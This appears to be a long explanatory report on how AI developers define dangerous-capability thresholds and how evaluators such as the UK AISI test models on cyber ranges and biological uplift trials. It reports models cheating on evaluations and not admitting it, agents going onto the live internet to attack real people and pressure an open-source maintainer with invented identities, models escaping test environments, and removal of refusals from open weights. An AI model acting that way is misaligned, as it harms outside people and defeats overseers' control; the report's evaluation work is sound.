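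OpenAI's thresholds are older, dating from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, which said the framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI still used the framework in September 2026 to classify its Astra model. It is now rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

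| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Required help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help that enables the actor to create a known threat | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars (definition for the whole framework) |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | None named | Existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | As above |
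| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | None needed to guide each step | None stated | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them | As above |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
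| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, cyber | No cyber threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*; a separate compliance framework covers it | – | – | – |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low- to medium-resourced actors | No generative AI | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at "severe" scale; a lower level covers "significant" harm |
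| Google, cyber | None named | No generative AI | Sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at "severe" scale |
| Meta, cyber and biological | Varies with the threat scenario | Uplift toward the scenario (2025 version) | Substantial contribution to any listed scenario | A catastrophic outcome |

The developers' biological thresholds are most alike in the actors they describe. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge, and Google's low- to medium-resourced actor could be the same person. But OpenAI's threshold covers only creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. A model that helped this person create a threat but not deploy it could therefore meet OpenAI's wording and fall short of Anthropic's. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new weapons, which describes a funded team. The Frontier Model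 Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also distinguishes between lowering barriers to known threats and helping with novel ones.

All three stated baselines avoid measuring a new model against its immediate predecessor. However, a baseline fixed at a past date is hard to reproduce. Evaluators can stop volunteers from using AI during an experiment, but they cannot easily find people in 2026 whose education and habits date from 2021. The "2021" group may therefore perform better than people did in 2021, or worse if they have come to rely on tools they can't use in the experiment.

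The cyber thresholds have less in common, because OpenAI's depend on a model's ability and Google's depend on extra harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls OpenAI's "High" level vague and points out that a model might enormously help human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI has still used its levels. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at "High", then announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers can find cyber thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

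Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* defined the "moderate" and "high" levels by how much uplift a model gave toward a threat scenario. If a model reached the "critical" level and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development.

Thresholds also change between versions of the same policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The July 2026 policy instead describes a well-resourced team, with a budget that a footnote puts in the millions of dollars. Anthropic (2026) revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it is concerned about. Assessments of two Anthropic models a year apart may therefore have been based on different hypothetical attackers.

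### One result and several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. In a laboratory exercise that safely stands in for producing a known biological agent, people with an undergraduate science degree succeed in 8 percent of attempts with a new model and 2 percent with only the tools of 2021. Experts estimate that an attack with this agent could kill about 40 people.

The result closely fits the wording of OpenAI's "High" threshold, because it involves novices, a known threat and the right baseline, and most people would call a fourfold improvement meaningful. It does not cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because the exercise did not include deployment, and 40 deaths are far below the existential threats and global destabilisation that Anthropic gives as examples of catastrophic risk. The model might reach Google's lower level, for significant harm, but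 not its level for severe harm. Meta's verdict would depend on whether its list includes a scenario like this.

Someone at OpenAI might object that its whole framework concerns severe harm, so an agent that kills 40 people should not count. On that reading, the same test result does not cross OpenAI's threshold either. If the experts had estimated 40,000 deaths, the severity requirement would no longer keep the result below any of these thresholds, even though the volunteers' success rates would be the same.

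The baseline can also change the verdict. Suppose a third group of volunteers, using the best AI models of 2023, succeeds in 6 percent of attempts. Volunteers using the new model then succeed four times as often as those using 2021 tools, but only 1.3 times as often as those using 2023 models.

### Testing for the worst case

The severity of the scenario matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an attempt to estimate, before the release, what someone determined to misuse the models could get from them.

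The researchers acted as a misuser with strong technical skills and plenty of computing power. Such a person could train the released model further, so testing it unaltered would have underestimated what they could do with it. The researchers therefore trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biological training let the model browse the web, and the cyber training used capture-the-flag exercises. They compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High" in both areas.

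The altered model performed worse than o3. It might give the public slightly more biological ability than other open-weight models do, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced what was already possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. OpenAI also reported that three independent groups of experts had reviewed the method, and that it adopted many of the changes they recommended.

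The study is much stronger evidence than a test of the unaltered model would have been, because few misusers could match OpenAI's knowledge of how to train its own models. But its main conclusion depends on the altered model being weaker than o3 and on o3 being below "High". If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated the open model too. The margin below "High" in biology was probably small. A few weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution.

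The "worst case" result is only a lower bound on what the weights could ever do, because the researchers were limited to the methods available at the time. Someone who downloaded the model in 2025 can apply better training methods and tools to the same weights in 2028. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but if the result changes, it can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model and not on open weights that people have already downloaded.

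Some people object that tests like this exaggerate the danger, because a scenario becomes improbable when every assumption favours the attacker. If one potential attacker in ten has the skill to retrain a model, one in ten has the money and one in five has the patience, and these traits are unrelated, only one in 500 has all three. Those few may have little use for the model, since attackers that skilled at AI could perhaps do the harm by other means. A developer that plans for them may withhold a model that would have helped thousands of researchers and defenders.

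But the one-in-500 figure is the chance that a particular attacker could alter the model, and with open weights only one person has to do it. That person can publish the altered version, which a novice can then use without any training skill. Suppose a thousand groups are able to retrain the model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so and sharing the result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The scenario to worry about may therefore be a novice misusing a model that an expert modified, although no single attacker has both the skill to modify the model and the intent to misuse it.

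Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies. The AI Lab Watch commentary considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. That argument is plausible for most cybercrime but weaker for biology, where the first successful attack could be a large one, and it does not apply to published weights. A developer that withholds a model because of an exaggerated worst case loses some benefits for a while but can still release it later.

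This asymmetry justifies a more severe test for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but it does not mean that any conceivable danger should prevent release. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable open model is already available. OpenAI compared its model with existing open models in 2025, and Google's framework also considers what other public models can do. For a fair comparison, the rival models should receive the same extra training. OpenAI noted that some existing open models came close to its altered model on most of the biological tests without this training. That supports its conclusion about 2025, because retraining the rivals could only have raised their scores.

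## Writing a scenario that another laboratory can run

A scenario specification should let an evaluator who has never spoken to the original team run the same test on another model and get a result that can be compared with the original team's.

"The Last Ones", a cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a useful example because AISI has tested models from several developers on it and has published a fair amount about the set-up. According to AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

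### Twelve fields

The table lists what a specification for such a test has to settle. Most of the entries for "The Last Ones" come from four sources:

- the April post
- a follow-up from May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation
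- *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI researchers

The entry on cheating comes from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. "Not stated" means AISI's posts and the joint assessment do not give the detail. The April post refers readers to a longer paper for more about the range.

| Field | What the specification has to settle | "The Last Ones" |
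|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and settings | Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, known only as earlier and newer; identifiers not stated |
| Safeguards | Which ones are on | Off for US models in the joint assessment; not stated for the spring runs |
| Starting information | What the model knows and can reach at the start | Access to the network; wording of the instructions not stated |
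| Target | Size, layout and weaknesses | About 20 machines in 4 subnets, with an intentional attack path |
| Defences present | Security software, staff, consequences of detection | No active defenders, no defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts |
| Tools and harness | Software, memory, internet access | Close to the simple set-up in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment; full list of tools and internet access not stated |
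| Computing budget | Limit per run, and its unit | 100 million tokens |
| Number of attempts | Separate runs, and submissions within a run | Usually 10 runs; 5 at the full budget for some older models |
| Permitted human help | Hints, restarts, repairs | AISI describes the attacks as autonomous; rules for staff not stated |
| Success criterion | What counts as finishing | All 32 steps within the budget |
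| Partial credit | Value of an unfinished run | Number of steps completed, averaged over runs |
| Treatment of cheating | Definition, detection, effect on the score | Staff review transcripts; how a run with cheating counts is not stated |

The actor's skill, money and time should determine most of the fields, so the actor is not a field itself. AISI does not match the range to a particular attacker in its posts, so readers have to decide which attacker the test represents.

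### What each gap does to the result

A model's public name can cover several versions. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may give evaluators more than one. AISI's April result was for one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and its May result was for a newer one that finished the range twice as often. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners, so the April result was for a different version from theirs.

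If the specification doesn't say whether safeguards should be on or off, a refusal can look like a lack of ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, occasionally refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the evaluators got round this by retrying the tasks a few times. A laboratory that scored each refusal as a failure would have reported a weaker model. Safeguards on a hosted model are harder to switch off because the developer has to agree.

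Mistakes about starting information can change the scenario without anyone noticing. In December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still no login credentials. The test was supposed to begin outside the network but in effect began inside it. A second laboratory that built the range from the intended specification would have given its models a harder task. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

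The description of the target should also show which skills each part of the range requires. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier Mythos checkpoint failed to complete it because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing. The failure therefore gave little information about the model's ability to attack physical equipment, but someone who knew only the range's purpose and the score would not have realised this.

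Leaving out the defences can be just as misleading, because "a corporate network" could describe a network with or without active defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked several simulated networks. Their success ranged from 41 to 100 percent when the networks did not respond, and from 0 to 55 percent after researchers added AI agents as defenders. Some of the best defences cost as little as $1.31 per session.

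The harness matters partly because a long attack produces far more text than a model can process at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the harness replaced earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes). A different summary might drop something from step 6 that the model needs at step 20. GPT-4 Turbo's results in the Naptime project show how much a harness can affect performance.

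The computing budget can be set in tokens or dollars, and the choice affects the comparison. When AISI compared prices in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Giving each model the same number of tokens makes sense for comparing their abilities. But if the attacker in the scenario has $85 to spend, one run with Opus should be compared with about 71 with DeepSeek.

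McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish performance as a curve over a range of budgets instead of a single score. Performance at large budgets suggests what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and performance at small budgets suggests what people with less money could. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so its score partly reflects where AISI stopped the test. Even a curve that levels off does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because a time limit or poor handling of memory can also flatten it.

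"Ten attempts" is also ambiguous, because an attempt could be a whole run or a single answer. AISI counts separate runs, each with its own token budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers within a single run, and in one version it was told after each answer whether it was right. On the range, which used a closely similar protocol, models were told whether they had finished but got no signal of partial progress. A laboratory that ended the run at the first wrong answer would be giving a harder test under the same description. Evaluators should also specify beforehand how to count interrupted runs. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, so the result could be reported as 11 of 11 or 11 of 12.

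Engineers running a test may help the model without realizing it. An engineer who restarts a frozen machine is probably just keeping the test running, but if the engineer also suggests that the model look again at something it found earlier, a run that would have stalled may succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thinks a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results are evidence only about autonomous attacks.

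### Scoring unfinished and dishonest runs

AISI gives partial credit on "The Last Ones" by counting completed steps, but the averages can be hard to interpret. The earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten runs. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, so the other seven averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 in every run would have the same average without ever taking over the network.

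Counting steps also gives each one the same value, although some are surely harder than others. Laboratories need to agree on what counts as a step, too. McFadyen and colleagues call all 32 steps milestones, while The Decoder describes nine milestones on AISI's chart, ending in full takeover. A score out of nine would not be comparable with a score out of 32. AISI warns that the point at which a model stalls does not show why it stalled, and an agreed scale would not change that. The model may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

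AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules in order to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. Common examples are searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. All five models AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because these figures include only attempts that an automated monitor detected.

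The rule for counting runs in which the model cheated can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model completes the task in five of ten runs, and the evaluators find that it cheated in two of those five. The score is 5 of 10 if they ignore the cheating, 3 of 10 if they count those two runs as failures, and 3 of 8 if they exclude them. If they replace the two runs with new ones, the score could be 3, 4 or 5 of 10.

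Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The models AISI tested did not reliably admit it, and they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all of its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Another laboratory would need considerable time to do the same, since a single run can be 100 million tokens long.

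### Results on "The Last Ones"

The table gives the published results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. The last column is a 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete runs | Average steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11–60% |
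| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | – | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2–40% |
| Two most capable closed models, unnamed | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 (the leading US models) | 31–83% and 40–89% |

The figure for GPT-5.5 changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result as 2 of 10. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. More runs, a new checkpoint or a change in scoring could each explain it, and the twelve fields would show which one did.

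AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because no one monitors the range for intruders and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The joint assessment adds that the range deliberately includes an attack path, whereas a real network may not have one that any attacker could find.

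Zero Energy removes some of these doubts. It has stronger security and no route planted by AISI, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. It is therefore no longer plausible that models can succeed only where someone has planted a route.

The objection about defenders still applies, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. It also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team.

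### What ten runs can show

The newer Mythos checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one, but with ten runs each, luck could explain much of the difference. The Wilson interval for a success rate *p* in *n* runs is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31 to 83 percent. The two ranges overlap a good deal.

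Overlapping intervals do not show whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the two checkpoints are equally good. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes among 20 runs, and the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5 percent. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a *p*-value of about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

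The newer checkpoint is still probably better. Someone who began with no opinion about either success rate (formally, a uniform prior on each) would now put the chance that it is better at about 90 percent. As further evidence, the newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had not solved it. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos checkpoint had equal scores, but their true success rates could be tens of percentage points apart.

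Ten runs are simply too few for a difference of this size. If two models' true success rates are 30 and 60 percent, Fisher's test on ten runs each will detect the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level only about one time in eight. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, evaluators need approximately

*n* = (1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

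runs for each model, where *a* and *b* are the true rates and *m* is their average. With 0.3 and 0.6 the answer is 42. Fisher's test is somewhat more cautious and needs nearly 50. At $85 a run, that costs a little over $4,000 per model, which is cheap for a decision about whether to release one.

Ranking models with similar success rates costs much more. To separate models with true rates of 60 and 70 percent, the same formula gives about 356 runs each, and Fisher's test needs about 375, or nearly $32,000 per model at the same price. The July results of 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 therefore give almost no evidence about which model is better. Ten runs per model can be enough to detect a large difference. Kimi K3's 1 of 10 differs from 7 of 10 with a *p*-value of about 0.02, though against 6 of 10 the value is 0.06.

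Evaluators can vary the number of runs from one comparison to another. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. If the number of runs varies, the specification would have to include the stopping rule, because a laboratory that keeps adding runs until its preferred model is ahead will often get the ranking it wants.

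Evaluators need more ranges to estimate how often a model defeats networks in general. Even a thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would give a very precise estimate only of how often it defeats one network of about 20 machines. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than those on its narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

All of these calculations also assume that runs are independent. In July 2026, AISI found that some of its own were not.

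### Realism and containment

The incident began during a routine test in which AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went outside the test and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

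Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 78 runs were not all independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. A success in one of those later runs could depend on work from an earlier one, which is a problem for the scores as well as for safety.

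AISI had chosen several of the conditions that made this possible because they made the test more realistic. It had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend.

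Other causes were plain mistakes. Some of the instructions were wrong and led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. These instructions explain only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent went beyond that scope even when it had everything it needed. AISI also had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

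AISI had already seen something similar. Its 21 July post on cheating describes a model given a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The incident was a warning about combining an impossible task with an open connection. AISI admits that it was too slow to reassess the risk of internet access as models improved.

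AISI's report also mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas AISI's agents already had an open connection. Stronger containment would address escapes, but when agents already have a connection, evaluators need to decide what those agents should be able to reach.

The simplest answer is to turn off internet access, as AISI did when it ran Zero Energy. Two models solved it anyway, so evaluators can sometimes find a dangerous ability in an isolated model. But if the models had failed, evaluators would not have known whether they would have succeeded with internet access.

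Evaluators can limit internet access without losing as much realism. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools. Evaluators could instead install those tools beforehand and list them in the specification. They could also allow connections to only a few approved addresses. AISI is building finer network controls such as this into its ranges, along with live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access in each case.

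A laboratory can also simulate the outside world along with the target. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Those attacks could not hurt anyone outside the simulation. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation, and hiding one is difficult. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in an isolated environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

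A specification for a dangerous test should therefore include the containment measures as well as the twelve fields. It should state which addresses the agent can reach, what the agent may not do, who is watching, and what makes them stop the run. If it lists only "internet access on, safeguards off", a second laboratory that follows it can repeat the accident. Some containment measures will also affect the score. For example, an instruction to leave outside systems alone rules out routes that a real attacker might take, so both laboratories have to use the same instruction.

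### The US practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, reports that the practices concern agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules, controls or safeguards.

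The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained the problem before agents resume work, and notify the government. The practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on its AI centre's experience of testing models securely. At an earlier workshop, NIST had proposed work on two kinds of incident: attacks on AI systems, and the misuse or malfunction of AI.

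In AISI's incident, it took three days to notice the agents' behaviour and about an hour to stop it, which shows why the detection phase matters. The practices are difficult to apply to this incident because they concern agents that undermine an operator's rules, and AISI had not given its agents explicit rules for the internet. A developer that wants to detect violations must write the rules down before the run begins, and the scenario specification is the natural place for them. The practices are also voluntary, so a developer may decide not to follow them.

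## Specifying and measuring help to a would-be biological attacker

A model on a cyber range can attempt the whole attack itself, and the range records how far it gets. In biology, a person still has to do most of the work by hand, often over weeks, so evaluators try to measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps that person. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, since a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may spoil a correct procedure through lack of practice.

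### From question sets to laboratories

The cheapest approximation is to test the model on questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on one set of questions about practical problems in virology. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write such questions in technical language. A beginner may be unable to ask them, so a high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it from the model and use it.

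In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model and judge how much it helped. Anthropic asks them for a rating from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). More than a dozen experts rated Claude Mythos Preview for its April 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Their median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Experts can assess ideas that would be unsafe to test, but they sometimes disagree sharply. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

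A written-plan trial measures help more directly. Volunteers draft a plan or a laboratory protocol, some with the model's help and some without it, and graders score the results. But a good plan can still fail in the laboratory, and Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain even after a perfect score.

Researchers try to close that gap with laboratory trials, in which volunteers carry out a proxy task by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished the task. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model had no effect,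 chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first one in about half of such trials. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task should above all be safe. Almost nobody should be able to finish it without AI, because otherwise the model has little room to help. The task should also match the threat model, be split into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and produce results that do not depend on an observer's opinion.

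A specification for a human trial, unlike one for a cyber range, has to state the participants' education and laboratory experience, how much training they get in using AI, whether they may study at home, and when staff may step in. These choices can make a trial more or less severe than its scenario. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave participants four hours of training in using AI but did not let them study at home, as a real attacker would.

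### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues describe their study as the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants safety training but no protocols, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

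The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models achieved it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

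The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group (*p* = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this count overstates the strength of the evidence because the same people appear at every step of a task.

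Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between people and between tasks. They estimate that AI assistance multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent chance that the true effect is positive. For the core sequence, the same model gives a multiplier of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the 2.9 (1.42³) that would come from applying the typical-task figure to each of three tasks in a row. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so its results are better treated as estimates to check in the next study than as confirmed findings.

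Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect with AI models of the same generation. Their 57 novices answered questions and did computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. Since the models were similar, the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably comes mostly from the tasks and how each team measured success. Part of the gap arises because 55.3 percent of people can already grow the cells without AI, so AI can multiply their success rate by at most about 1.8.

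The laboratory test also revealed weaknesses that a written test can miss. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The heaviest users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem: models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

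Hong and colleagues' figures are not an upper limit on what 2026 models can do, and the researchers themselves advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available partway through. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. The trial is still useful evidence that a large advantage on paper can shrink greatly in the laboratory. Showing whether 2026 models have closed that gap would require a new laboratory trial.

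Succeeding in the trial would have required less than carrying out an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Because the actual completion rates were much lower, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

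Suppose a new trial has to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level. A slightly simpler version of the formula for cyber-range runs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / (*b* − *a*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two success rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or about 317 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. (The fuller formula gives 320.) Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI improved success, which would reduce the number to about 250.

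The rarer success is, the more people a trial needs to detect the same ratio. Detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 percent takes about 79 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent takes more than 2,300. This complicates Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose a task that almost nobody can finish unaided. Such a task works well if the model makes it easy, but if it remains hard with the model, nearly everyone in both groups fails and the trial provides little information. This is roughly what happened with the core tasks in 2025.

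### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline affects both a trial's result and the number of people it needs. In this invented example, 10 percent of novices succeed with a new model. The last column gives the number of people needed for 80 percent power.

| Comparison group has | Success without the new model | Ratio | Percentage points added | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.5% | 20 | 9.5 | about 80 |
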